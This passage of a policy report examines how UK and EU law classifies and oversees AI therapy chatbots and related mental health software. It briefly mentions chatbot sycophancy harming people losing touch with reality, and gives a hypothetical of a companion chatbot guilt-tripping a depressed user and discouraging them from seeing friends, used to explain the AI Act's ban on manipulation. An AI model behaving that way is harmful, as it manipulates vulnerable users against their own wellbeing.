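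Great Britain still uses classification rules from a 1993 EU directive written mainly with physical equipment in mind. Under these rules, a treatment device that delivers energy to the body, such as a headset that passes an electric current through the scalp, is in class IIa or higher. A diagnostic device is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". Most other mental health software is in class I.

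A conversation delivers no energy in this sense, so a therapy chatbot that treats depression but doesn't diagnose it seems to belong in class I, even if its users are severely ill and have no clinician. A symptom checker for the public may be in class IIa, because even a tentative diagnosis can count as direct diagnosis when the user is not a professional. Software that tells someone they may be depressed could therefore need an independent check that a chatbot treating them for months might not need. That seems the wrong way round, since the chatbot has many more chances to do harm.

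The EU has since replaced the directive with stricter rules. The MHRA says these put almost all mental health software that counts as a device in class IIa or higher. The EU rules also apply in Northern Ireland, and many app stores treat the UK as one market, so the MHRA tells makers who sell through these stores to comply with the rules of both Great Britain and Northern Ireland. On that reading, a therapy chatbot sold in one of these stores would usually need an independent check. The class I route would mainly help products that reach people in other ways, such as through an employer or a health service in England.

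#### A triage tool in class IIa

The MHRA gives one detailed example of a higher-class product, a tool that collects patient information and uses AI or other complex algorithms to estimate how likely patients are to have particular mental health conditions. Clinicians rely on the results to make provisional diagnoses and choose treatment pathways, and they spend less time assessing each patient. In the example, evidence shows that assessments become more accurate, fewer patients have to change treatment, and people recover sooner.

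The tool is in class IIa because its output is decisive, even though a clinician is involved. Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps assess people who refer themselves to NHS talking therapies, is a real product of roughly this kind. Its maker obtained class IIa certification in 2023.

A maker that thinks clinicians don't rely on a tool this heavily can still choose class I, but it must gather evidence of this before selling the product and keep monitoring how people use it. The MHRA suggests building checks into the software, such as asking clinicians to record what other information they used and flagging cases where they overruled the tool. These checks are sensible because busy clinicians may start to trust a tool more than its maker intended.

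Companies already classify products that use language models as class I. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes TORTUS, which drafts clinicians' notes from recorded consultations, as self-declared class I. That may well be correct for a note-taking tool. But a company selling an AI therapist could make the same declaration, and no independent reviewer would see it before patients used the product.

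#### A long-awaited reform

In June 2022, after a consultation that included a chapter on software and AI, the UK government outlined a reform of device law that would replace these rules, according to its publication *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The July 2026 version of the MHRA's guidance still described the new legal text on software classes as under development.

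### How much harm goes unreported

The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review by Gómez Bergin and colleagues in which only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results paper. A paper that mentions no harms is therefore weak evidence that there were none. The trials also differed in how they judged whether an event was serious or related to the product. The 26% figure covers published trials, so it doesn't show how many incidents companies report to the MHRA.

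Since 16 June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had clearer and stronger duties to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA added mental health examples to its reporting guidance, such as an AI assessment that leads to a misdiagnosis or the wrong treatment. It also warns that therapy chatbots might enable suicidal thoughts or delusions. The examples should help companies recognise that a conversation can be a serious incident even when the software had no technical fault.

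These duties apply only to medical devices. If a company wrongly decides that its chatbot is a wellbeing product, it will probably not send incident reports, and the MHRA will have less reason to look at the chatbot. Reports from users and clinicians could fill some of this gap. Anyone can report a problem with a medicine or device through the agency's Yellow Card scheme. The agency has edited the scheme's website to make clear that it also covers digital mental health products, according to its project page, also called *Digital Mental Health Technology*.

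The MHRA also publishes advice for the public, and with NHS England it has produced tip sheets and animations for patients, carers and professionals. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes five things to look for in a product, including what it claims to do, who it is for and what evidence supports it. It also cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. A checklist can help a parent or teacher comparing apps, but someone who opens a chatbot in distress at night probably won't consult one.

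### Broad on paper, thin in enforcement

The British test covers many products, but it depends on companies applying it honestly or expecting to be caught if they don't. Commenting on software in general, the health technology trade body ABHI told the MHRA that enforcement for self-declared class I products had been "especially low-visibility". It argued that traditional enforcement is aimed at obvious failures, whereas software usually does harm indirectly, for example when people trust a misleading output.

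ABHI's members have a commercial interest in this, since companies that pay for compliance lose out to competitors that don't, but they still have a point. The MHRA may deal with some companies privately, but a private warning corrects only one product. A published decision on a therapy chatbot would show every other maker how the agency distinguishes low mood from depression, which is hard to work out from the guidance alone.

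HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents to research for a national review of healthcare AI disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such consultations tend to have strong views, so the figure reflects the views of those who work with the rules more than those of the public.

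### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) carried out the review. The MHRA set up the Commission as an independent advisory body in September 2025, and the Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The UK government accepted all of them less than four weeks later in its *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

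The recommendations on class I matter most for therapy chatbots. According to HTN, the Commission found that companies self-declare many AI products as class I, so regulators and patients have a limited understanding of the risks and benefits. It concluded that some may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them. It recommends a clearer definition of a medical device, a classification system that deals with the "known limitations" of self-declaration, and fines for makers who break the rules.

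Moving AI therapists into class IIa would take their makers time and money, and some might leave the market as Ash did. But software that treats depression should arguably face at least as much scrutiny as software that detects it. A reform could still spare simple products, such as breathing exercises and mood diaries, which rarely put anyone in danger. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the MHRA to consider regulating software by function, which might make such distinctions easier.

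The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would earn fuller authorisation by showing that the model was safe in real use. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use, and the public could search its safety information, including any adverse incidents.

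Staged authorisation resembles an approach the FDA is considering, in which a company supplies less evidence before sale and more afterwards. It would suit a triage tool in an NHS clinic, where staff can watch how the tool performs. It is less clear who would supervise a chatbot that people download at home, since staged authorisation would rely partly on partnerships with healthcare providers, and many people turn to chatbots because they have no provider. At an earlier meeting, the Commission discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers, according to its *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*.

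The recommendations aren't specific to mental health. BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), a response from a professional body for counsellors and psychotherapists, notes that much of the Commission's report concerns physical health. BACP welcomes the stronger enforcement powers but calls the recommendations "a starting point" and says mental health needs much more work. It also says that AI can support therapists but can't replicate their empathy and understanding. Device law doesn't settle whether a chatbot is as good as a person, because a regulator assesses whether it is safe and does what its maker claims.

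### The next phase

Some of the mental health work is under way in the second phase of the MHRA's project with NICE, which runs from May 2026 to autumn 2028. The MHRA has sponsored a standard from BSI, the British standards body, on how to design the main clinical trial of a digital mental health product. The standard covers what to compare the product with, whom to recruit, how to measure safety and engagement, and how long to follow participants. BSI plans to publish it in early 2027.

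On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for testing new approaches) where developers and regulators will work out how to evaluate AI products for mental health. A separate phase of the main AI Airlock, which opened for applications in October, focuses on monitoring devices after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Both programmes could give the MHRA better ways to assess a chatbot, but developers have to apply to take part, and a company that has decided its chatbot is only a wellbeing product has little reason to apply.

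## What the NHS requires before it uses a tool

A company that wants the NHS to use its product has to meet conditions that medical device law does not impose. As a buyer, the NHS can ask whether a product works with its record systems, whether NHS staff can run it safely, and whether NHS therapists know how to deliver the therapy. In England, it does this through baseline criteria, two clinical safety standards and assessments of the evidence.

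### The baseline criteria

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* requires a maker to fill in a standard form covering clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability, and interoperability (the ability to exchange data with other systems). Specialists at the NHS organisation that wants the product then check the answers. NHS England introduced the current form, which has a quarter fewer questions, on 24 February 2026 and told buyers to stop using the old one by 6 April.

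DTAC covers more products than device law does. It applies to CBT apps that are medical devices and to apps that help people manage their own wellbeing, so a company can't avoid it by dropping its medical claims. It also applies to free trials and to products that an NHS organisation only recommends. It is not meant for general-purpose software used in healthcare, such as a payroll system.

None of DTAC's five areas covers whether a therapy works. A chatbot could protect its users' data and refer emergencies to a clinician without improving anyone's depression. DTAC is not a legal requirement, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, although buyers treat it as a minimum.

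Makers must keep a form up to date for each version of a product. That could be a useful check on chatbots built on another company's language model, but only if the maker counts a change of model as a new version.

Each buyer generally makes its own assessment, so a small company may have to answer the same questions many times. NHS England does not endorse any outside certification scheme, but it is considering its own scheme and a central store for completed forms. Either would save work on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as how the product encrypts data, but not on questions whose answers depend on the clinic, such as how safely it will use the product.

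### Safety duties for the maker and the user

Two further standards deal with clinical risk. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that use them. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards*.

DCB0129 requires the maker to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. Under DCB0160, the NHS organisation must check that the maker has complied, consider how staff and patients will use the product, and carry out its own risk assessment. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* advises organisations not to adopt a product that does not comply.

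Suppose a chatbot supports patients between therapy sessions and alerts the clinic when a message suggests suicidal thoughts. The maker would have to treat a missed message as a hazard and show how it has reduced the risk. The clinic would have to consider what happens when an alert arrives at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and nobody is at work. Only the clinic can answer that, and even an accurate alert is useless if nobody reads it. Requiring the clinic to assess this risk is probably the most valuable thing the NHS adds to device law.

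Many organisations apparently haven't followed the standards. In January 2025, a council of clinical safety officers warned that past failures to comply could put patients at risk, according to a Digital Health story listed by MediFormatica. NHS England is now revising both standards and held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It has already dropped a DTAC requirement that the maker's safety officer take NHS training.

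### NICE's conditional recommendations

NICE looks at whether products work. Its early value assessments let the NHS use a promising product for a few years while researchers collect better evidence.

In May 2023, NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* recommended three online CBT programmes on this basis: Beating the Blues, Deprexis and Space from Depression. Patients were to use them with a therapist's support in NHS Talking Therapies, England's free service for anxiety and depression. The committee had 46 papers on 32 studies, including 14 randomised trials. Most of the comparative studies used a waiting list or usual care as the control, and few of the 32 studies reported on adverse events. NICE therefore asked for data on recovery, deterioration, relapse, adverse effects, why people stop treatment, and how much staff time the programmes take.

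NICE restricted three other products, Wysa, Iona Mind and Minddistrict, to research approved by an ethics committee. It had limited evidence for Wysa, a chatbot app, and no evidence within the scope of its assessment for the other two.

For anxiety disorders, NICE conditionally recommended five products and asked for the same kinds of data. It judged that digital therapies may reduce symptoms in the disorders they were designed for. It again limited Wysa to research, along with Iona Mind, Minddistrict and several others.

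A recommended product must also pass a separate review before Talking Therapies services use it. Under NHS England's *Digitally enabled therapies assessment criteria*, two clinicians test the product and compare its content with the treatment that the service's therapists are trained to give. By the end of 2025, NHS England had published results for eleven products, of which six complied fully, two complied partially and three failed. The table shows what happened to the eight that NICE had recommended.

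| Product | Condition | NHS England's review | Status with NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space from Depression | Depression | Compliant | Still recommended |
| Beating the Blues | Depression | Compliant | Removed February 2024 |
| Deprexis | Depression | Not compliant | Removed January 2025 |
| Space from Anxiety | Generalised anxiety | Compliant after changes | Still recommended |
| iCT-SAD | Social anxiety | Compliant with a specialist CBT therapist | Still recommended |
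| iCT-PTSD | Post-traumatic stress | Compliant with a specialist CBT therapist | Still recommended |
| Spring | Post-traumatic stress | Compliant with a specialist CBT therapist, once crisis information is added | Still recommended |
| Perspectives | Body dysmorphic disorder | Not compliant | Still recommended |

NICE removed Beating the Blues because its maker had stopped trading, and Deprexis because it was no longer available in the UK. So the guidance lost two of its three depression programmes within about twenty months, for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Requiring a company to collect data is of little use if it closes before doing so. NICE has promised to review the depression guidance by May 2027, within four years of publication.

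NHS England's and NICE's checks are not fully consistent. Perspectives failed NHS England's review because it offers a less intensive treatment for body dysmorphic disorder than NICE's guidance supports, and the staff who would deliver it have no training in the condition. NHS England also exempts products from its effectiveness test if NICE has conditionally recommended them. To pass that test, a product normally needs evidence that patients do at least as well with it as with the service's ordinary therapy. The four anxiety products that passed NHS England's review were all exempt, so the NHS can use them before anyone has shown that they meet its usual standard. This is defensible as a temporary arrangement with a therapist overseeing treatment, but it makes the promised review important.

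### Why a language model would struggle to pass

NICE does not describe any of the eight recommended products as generative AI. They consist mostly of fixed modules, videos and exercises. NICE mentions AI in two of the products it held back. Iona Mind uses machine learning to adapt its programme, and Wysa includes a chatbot. But NICE held them back because the evidence for them was limited, and it did the same with Minddistrict, whose description mentions no AI.

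NHS England's review could be a bigger obstacle for a chatbot that writes its own replies. Deprexis had adequate evidence of effectiveness but failed because too much of its content fell outside the approved treatments. Before Space from Anxiety could pass, SilverCloud had to remove its material on other anxiety disorders. A therapy chatbot that discusses whatever the user raises, such as panic attacks, grief or an argument at work, would be very hard to approve, and assessors could check only a sample of its replies.

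This strictness is reasonable because a therapist can't easily supervise a treatment they haven't learned. But NICE's clinical experts noted that depression and anxiety often occur together. Wysa's programme for generalised anxiety, which delivers structured CBT through seven "conversations" and regular chatbot check-ins, may offer a compromise. NHS England accepted its content but wanted more research on its effects.

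### Chatbots that take referrals

In the NHS, chatbots are most established at the point where people ask for help. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025) conditionally recommended Limbic Access and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, which collect a patient's details and questionnaire scores before a clinician's assessment. About 40% of Talking Therapies services were already using Limbic Access before NICE recommended it.

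NICE had modest evidence, with ten sources on Limbic Access and three on Wysa's assistant. Most had no comparison group, and most came from the companies or researchers connected to them. A peer-reviewed study found that Limbic Access saved 12.7 minutes per assessment, while Wysa reported savings of 16 to 21 minutes. Licence fees were no more than £6.59 per referral, so either tool would need to save only a few minutes to pay for itself.

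NICE considered the risk low because a clinician still makes the assessment and patients can refer themselves in other ways. Some of its experts worried that the software might present information selectively and steer the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. NICE wants studies that compare assessments with and without the tools. The companies must arrange the funding, confirm each year that the work is under way and submit the results after three years. If they don't, NICE may withdraw its recommendation.

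### Trials of AI in Talking Therapies

NHS patients have used at least one tool built on a language model. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied Limbic Care, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to help patients with CBT exercises between group sessions. Clinicians ran the sessions and chose the exercises, and safety software monitored patients' conversations with the app.

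The study covered 244 patients at five Talking Therapies services, in groups that started between October 2023 and January 2024. The 150 who chose the app attended more sessions, dropped out less often and recovered more often than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets. Patients who used the app more also did better.

These results are encouraging but don't show that the app caused the improvement, because patients chose whether to use it. People who sign up for extra help with their CBT homework are probably more motivated, and motivated patients tend to do better anyway. The groups were similar in age, symptoms and waiting time, among other things, but they may still have differed in motivation. Most of the researchers also worked for Limbic, the app's maker.

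The NHS classed the study as a clinical audit, so it needed no separate ethics approval, although patients opted in and agreed to the use of their anonymised data. NICE's depression and anxiety assessments did not include Limbic Care. The products that NICE had assessed and found short of evidence could be used only in research approved by an ethics committee. A newer product can therefore face fewer restrictions than an older one because NICE hasn't assessed it yet.

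Randomised trials would give clearer answers, but recruiting for them can be hard. *Real world testing of an artificial intelligence conversational agent* describes a trial of Wysa among people waiting for Talking Therapies in London. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and ended up with 76, assigning two-thirds of them to the app. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. The low uptake also matters because a chatbot can do little to relieve a waiting list if most of the people on it don't want to use one.

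### Advice to patients and rules for staff

NHS England's leaders have warned patients against using public chatbots as therapists. On 24 December 2025, Adrian James, its national medical director for mental health, called AI a "fantastic resource when used appropriately" but said it could sometimes be dangerous (Newton, 2025, *Do not rely upon AI chatbots for mental health support at Christmas*). He was most worried about how chatbots' sycophancy affects people who are losing touch with reality, according to LBC. He told people to call 111 in a crisis, or to see their GP or refer themselves to Talking Therapies. Claire Murdoch, NHS England's national mental health director, gave a similar message to teenagers and young adults, The Independent reported.

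For staff, the most detailed guidance concerns AI scribes. NHS England published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) on 27 April 2025 and issued a third version of its technical guidance on 29 July 2026. Organisations should train their staff and usually delete recordings once someone has verified the summary, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. That advice covers all of healthcare. In *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance* (2026), published in May, the Royal College of Psychiatrists noted that little of the existing guidance was specific to mental health, learning disability and neurodiversity services, and promised a joint document with NHS England by September.

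Local rules fill some of the gaps. ELFT (2026), an NHS trust that provides mental health care in East London, forbids staff to use generative AI with patient data unless its Digital Solutions Board has approved it. Such rules matter more as general-purpose tools spread, because DTAC is not designed for them. NHS England is giving Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 505,000 staff, according to Digital Health.

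The government says AI should support mental health services, not replace them. In March 2026, the health minister gave triage support, managing appointments and updating records as examples of this supporting role (Ahmed, 2026, *Mental Health Services*).

### People who never reach the gate

Before an NHS service offers a digital therapy, someone should have examined the evidence, a named person should be responsible for the maker's safety work, and the service should have planned for emergencies. None of this applies when a person downloads a chatbot at home. In *Mental Health*, Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in January that public AI applications the NHS has not deployed, such as ChatGPT and Character.ai, "are not regulated as medical technologies". He also said his department had no estimate of how many chatbots offer mental health advice. Under the MHRA's test, a therapy chatbot sold directly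 to the public can still be a medical device, although his answer could give the impression that only products used by the NHS qualify.

Most people with anxiety or depression are outside these checks. About 670,000 people a year have a course of treatment in Talking Therapies, which NICE's experts estimate is around 13% of those with the conditions. Tougher requirements for NHS products would not help the rest, and could make things slightly worse if they left the NHS with less to offer people waiting for treatment.

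The NHS could reach more people by offering a tested tool of its own. In June 2025, the government said its plans for the NHS App could include "AI-driven virtual support" as a first point of contact for mental health (Digital Health, *NHS App could offer AI-driven mental health support*, 2025). The app has more than 39 million registered users. A chatbot in the app should have to meet DTAC and both safety standards, but it would also need to be good enough that people chose it over the chatbot already on their phone.

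## The EU's device rules and AI Act

The EU regulates AI mental health tools mainly through two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, covers products with a medical purpose. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and is phasing in, covers AI systems of every kind. How strictly the AI Act regulates a chatbot depends largely on the MDR. A chatbot sold to treat depression will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems because the MDR requires an independent check of it. Under the AI Act, a similar chatbot sold for relaxation usually only has to make clear that it is a machine.

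### What the MDR leaves out

As in the US and the UK, the maker's intended purpose decides whether software is a medical device. The MDR's list of medical purposes includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating and alleviating a disease. Recital 19, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, adds that software for general purposes is not a device, even when a hospital uses it, and nor is software for "life-style and well-being purposes".

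The evidence of a product's intended purpose is what its maker says on the label and in the instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), decided under the MDR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device unless its maker intended a medical purpose.

Recital 19 has no risk test like the one in the FDA's wellness policy, so a companion chatbot that lonely people talk to for hours a day is not a device if its maker markets it only for companionship. But the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's tolerance for claims that a product "may help living well with anxiety". Such a claim would be risky in Europe because alleviating a disease is a medical purpose.

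Makers look for more detail in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The guidance, which is not legally binding, was written by representatives of the member states and revised in June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), the revision clarified how to describe an intended purpose and how to treat software made of several modules. It also brought AI expressly into the guidance's scope but changed nothing of substance, according to Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025).

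### Rule 11

The MDR's Rule 11 determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). Software that monitors physiological processes has its own provisions, and all other software is in class I.

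The coordination group reads "information used to take decisions" as a description of medical software in general. That leaves little room to argue that a therapy chatbot belongs in class I because it delivers treatment rather than informing decisions about it. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the rule's broad wording has often put products in class IIa or IIb. Another firm, Baker McKenzie (2025), includes most self-management apps for patients among the software affected. There are still exceptions, and the 2025 revision added a new example of class I software, but the consultancy OpenRegulatory still called the class I situation "a mess".

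Therapy software can also fall into a higher class than IIa. Bad advice to a suicidal user could contribute to a death, so the class may depend on whether the maker excludes people with severe depression. Separately, Rule 22 puts treatment devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The coordination group's example is cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to diagnostic feedback. Read strictly, the rule could cover a chatbot that gives users a weekly depression questionnaire and adjusts the therapy to the score. Makers therefore have a reason to keep assessment and therapy separate, although a good therapist would combine them.

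### The AI Act's four tiers

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The table shows how the tiers apply to mental health tools, with the dates as they stood in December 2026.

| Tier | Mental health example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A school uses cameras to infer pupils' moods | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk, as a regulated product | A class IIa therapy chatbot | 2 August 2028 |
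| High-risk, as a listed use | Software infers callers' emotions from their voices | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties | A wellness or companion chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | An AI system sorts a library of meditation recordings | No specific duties |

A product can be in more than one tier. A class IIa chatbot, for example, must also tell users that they are talking to AI.

#### Manipulation and vulnerable users

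Two of the prohibitions could apply to chatbots for distressed people. The Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so chronic depression could count.

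A companion chatbot that told a depressed user it would suffer if they logged off, and discouraged them from seeing friends, might break either rule. The company need not have intended the harm, because the technique's effect can be enough. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot substantially distorted the user's behaviour and that significant harm was likely, which is difficult when the user was already unwell. A chatbot that only gave poor advice would probably not break either rule.

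Therapy also tries to change behaviour, sometimes in ways the patient resists at first. A recital says the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for instance with the patient's explicit consent. A company that has said its wellness app is not treatment would find it harder to rely on this recital.

#### Emotions in a voice and in a text

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally a high-risk use. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, so a chatbot is not covered merely because it detects that a user is sad. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice.

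A chatbot that infers despair from the words "I can't face tomorrow" is analysing what the user said, not how their body behaved, so it isn't using biometric data in this sense. It probably would be if it drew the same conclusion from a trembling voice or the rhythm of the user's typing. A company could therefore move its product into the high-risk tier by adding a voice mode that infers sadness from how the user sounds.

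There is some doubt about whether the ban on inferring emotions at work and school covers text, because the ban itself does not mention biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) exclude text by reading the ban together with the definition of emotion recognition, but a court could disagree. Excluding text is also hard to justify on privacy grounds, since a diary entry can reveal more about someone's mental state than their face does.

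The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly, as covering therapeutic uses of certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress or burnout. An employer could therefore break the law by offering staff a wellness app that infers their mood from their voices, while a certified treatment device that uses the same technique could qualify for the exception.

#### Why the therapy chatbot is high-risk

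Article 6(1) classifies a product as high-risk if it meets a few conditions. Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same language model. One sells its chatbot as a treatment for mild depression, and the other as a way to unwind after work.

1. Both chatbots are AI systems, because a language model infers from its input how to reply.
2. The product must be covered by one of the safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I, or be a safety component of a product that is. The MDR is on the list. The depression chatbot is a medical device, so it passes this test. The relaxation chatbot is not a device, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it.
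3. The safety law must require an independent body to assess the product. A notified body has to assess class IIa devices, so the depression chatbot is high-risk.

The relaxation chatbot could still be high-risk if its use is on the Act's separate list in Annex III. That list includes emotion recognition and emergency patient triage, but not emotional support or conversation with vulnerable people. Most wellness chatbots therefore only have to meet the transparency duties, regardless of what their actual conversations with users contain.

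Under the third test, a class I medical device is not high-risk under Article 6(1), because its maker can certify it without a notified body. Any change to Rule 11 that moved therapy software into class I would therefore also remove it from the high-risk tier, even if the AI Act itself did not change.

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, under new Commission guidance AI in a regulated product can be high-risk because of how the product could realistically fail, not just because of its stated purpose. This could affect a classifier that checks for suicidal messages in a therapy device. It would not apply to wellness chatbots, which fail in similar ways but are not regulated products.

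#### What the tiers require

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The maker must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Human oversight is the hardest requirement to apply to a therapy chatbot that people use alone at night.

The maker of a wellness chatbot must let users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This would stop a chatbot from passing as a human counsellor, but it would change little for the many people who confide in chatbots because they know no person is listening.

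### What changed in July 2026

The EU originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 and those for medical devices a year later. The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed both in its first substantive amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment is known as the AI Omnibus or Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from a larger package of digital reforms so that the new dates could take effect in time. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

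High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A device already on sale by then generally won't have to comply until its manufacturer significantly changes its design. Replacing the underlying language model might well count as such a change.

Although the amendment postponed some duties, the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Chatbots must already identify themselves as AI, because the extra time on transparency applies to a separate duty to mark AI-generated content. The amendment also banned AI that generates intimate images of real people without their consent.

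For medical devices, the most contentious issue was whether the high-risk duties should apply at all. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Under Section B, the high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further rules to apply them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. But in the Omnibus deal of 7 May, the Parliament and the member states agreed to leave devices in Section A, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. The steps above therefore describe current law, although the high-risk duties at the end of them won't apply to devices until August 2028.

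### The proposal to revise the MDR

The December 2025 proposal would mainly simplify the MDR itself and is not yet law. The Parliament's health committee adopted a position on 3 December 2026 that "largely" kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote later that month. The Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final version.

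#### A new Rule 11 that may change little

The proposal would rewrite Rule 11 to make class I the starting point for medical software. RAPS reported that an official told a conference the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high. However, the exceptions seem to cover almost every situation. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) puts software in class IIa if its output is for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation", and in a higher class if the situation is serious or critical.

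*Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026) is a letter to the German health ministry from GAIA, a Hamburg company that makes digital therapies. It sets out the problem as a grid, with the seriousness of the patient's situation on one side and what the software does on the other. "Driving" clinical management means guiding the next step in care, and "informing" it means supplying information that a clinician may or may not use. The table combines the company's two grids, with its suggested changes in brackets.

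| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa (GAIA: I) |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa (GAIA: I) | IIa (GAIA: I) |

No square in the Commission's version is class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above. The law firm A&O Shearman thinks the change could put significantly more software in class I. That seems to be what the Commission wants, but it is difficult to reconcile with the wording. The industry association COCIR complains that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. It wants to drop the distinction between informing and driving, and to take account of whether a health professional oversees the software.

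For therapy chatbots, the new rule could even be stricter than the current one. Software that treats a serious condition would be in class IIb, and depression can be serious. GAIA's amendment would not change this, because it would relax the rule only for software that supports clinical decisions. COCIR's idea is more relevant because it would let regulators distinguish a chatbot that a therapist supervises from one that a patient uses alone.

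#### Lighter checks and easier updates

Other parts of the proposal would affect therapy chatbots more directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would remove the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would examine the technical file of one representative device from a group, or sometimes from a company's whole range. Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report less severe incidents. They could also count more kinds of study as clinical data, including published studies without peer review.

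Notified bodies and makers could also agree on predetermined change control plans like the FDA's, which would suit chatbots built on another company's model. But checking one representative product makes less sense for chatbots than for surgical scissors, because two chatbots from the same company can behave quite differently if one has different instructions or a newer model. A notified body might not look closely at both.

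The proposal would also clarify that member states may, on public health grounds, order online providers of diagnosis or therapy to stop. That could be useful against a company with no office in the EU.

### Double regulation or a second safeguard

Device makers argue that they must prove the same things twice. The MDR already requires them to manage risks, test software, evaluate it clinically and monitor it after sale, and many of the AI Act's requirements overlap with these. Simmons & Simmons suggest that high-risk status may add little or nothing to the safety of medical devices. Industry also says the MDR alone is hard to comply with. MedTech Europe, the main trade association, blames it for certification bottlenecks, fewer products for patients and unsustainable pressure on small companies in *Revision proposal is first step towards fixing Europe's complex Medical Devices* (2025). About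 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission, and 51 notified bodies serve the whole market.

The duplication is real but smaller than it sounds, because a maker can combine the paperwork for both laws and one notified body can carry out both assessments. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal confirmed that devices would follow the MDR's procedure. The AI Act also adds requirements that would be useful for chatbots, such as specific rules on training data and automatic logs. If a chatbot mishandles a crisis, investigators will want a record of what it wrote.

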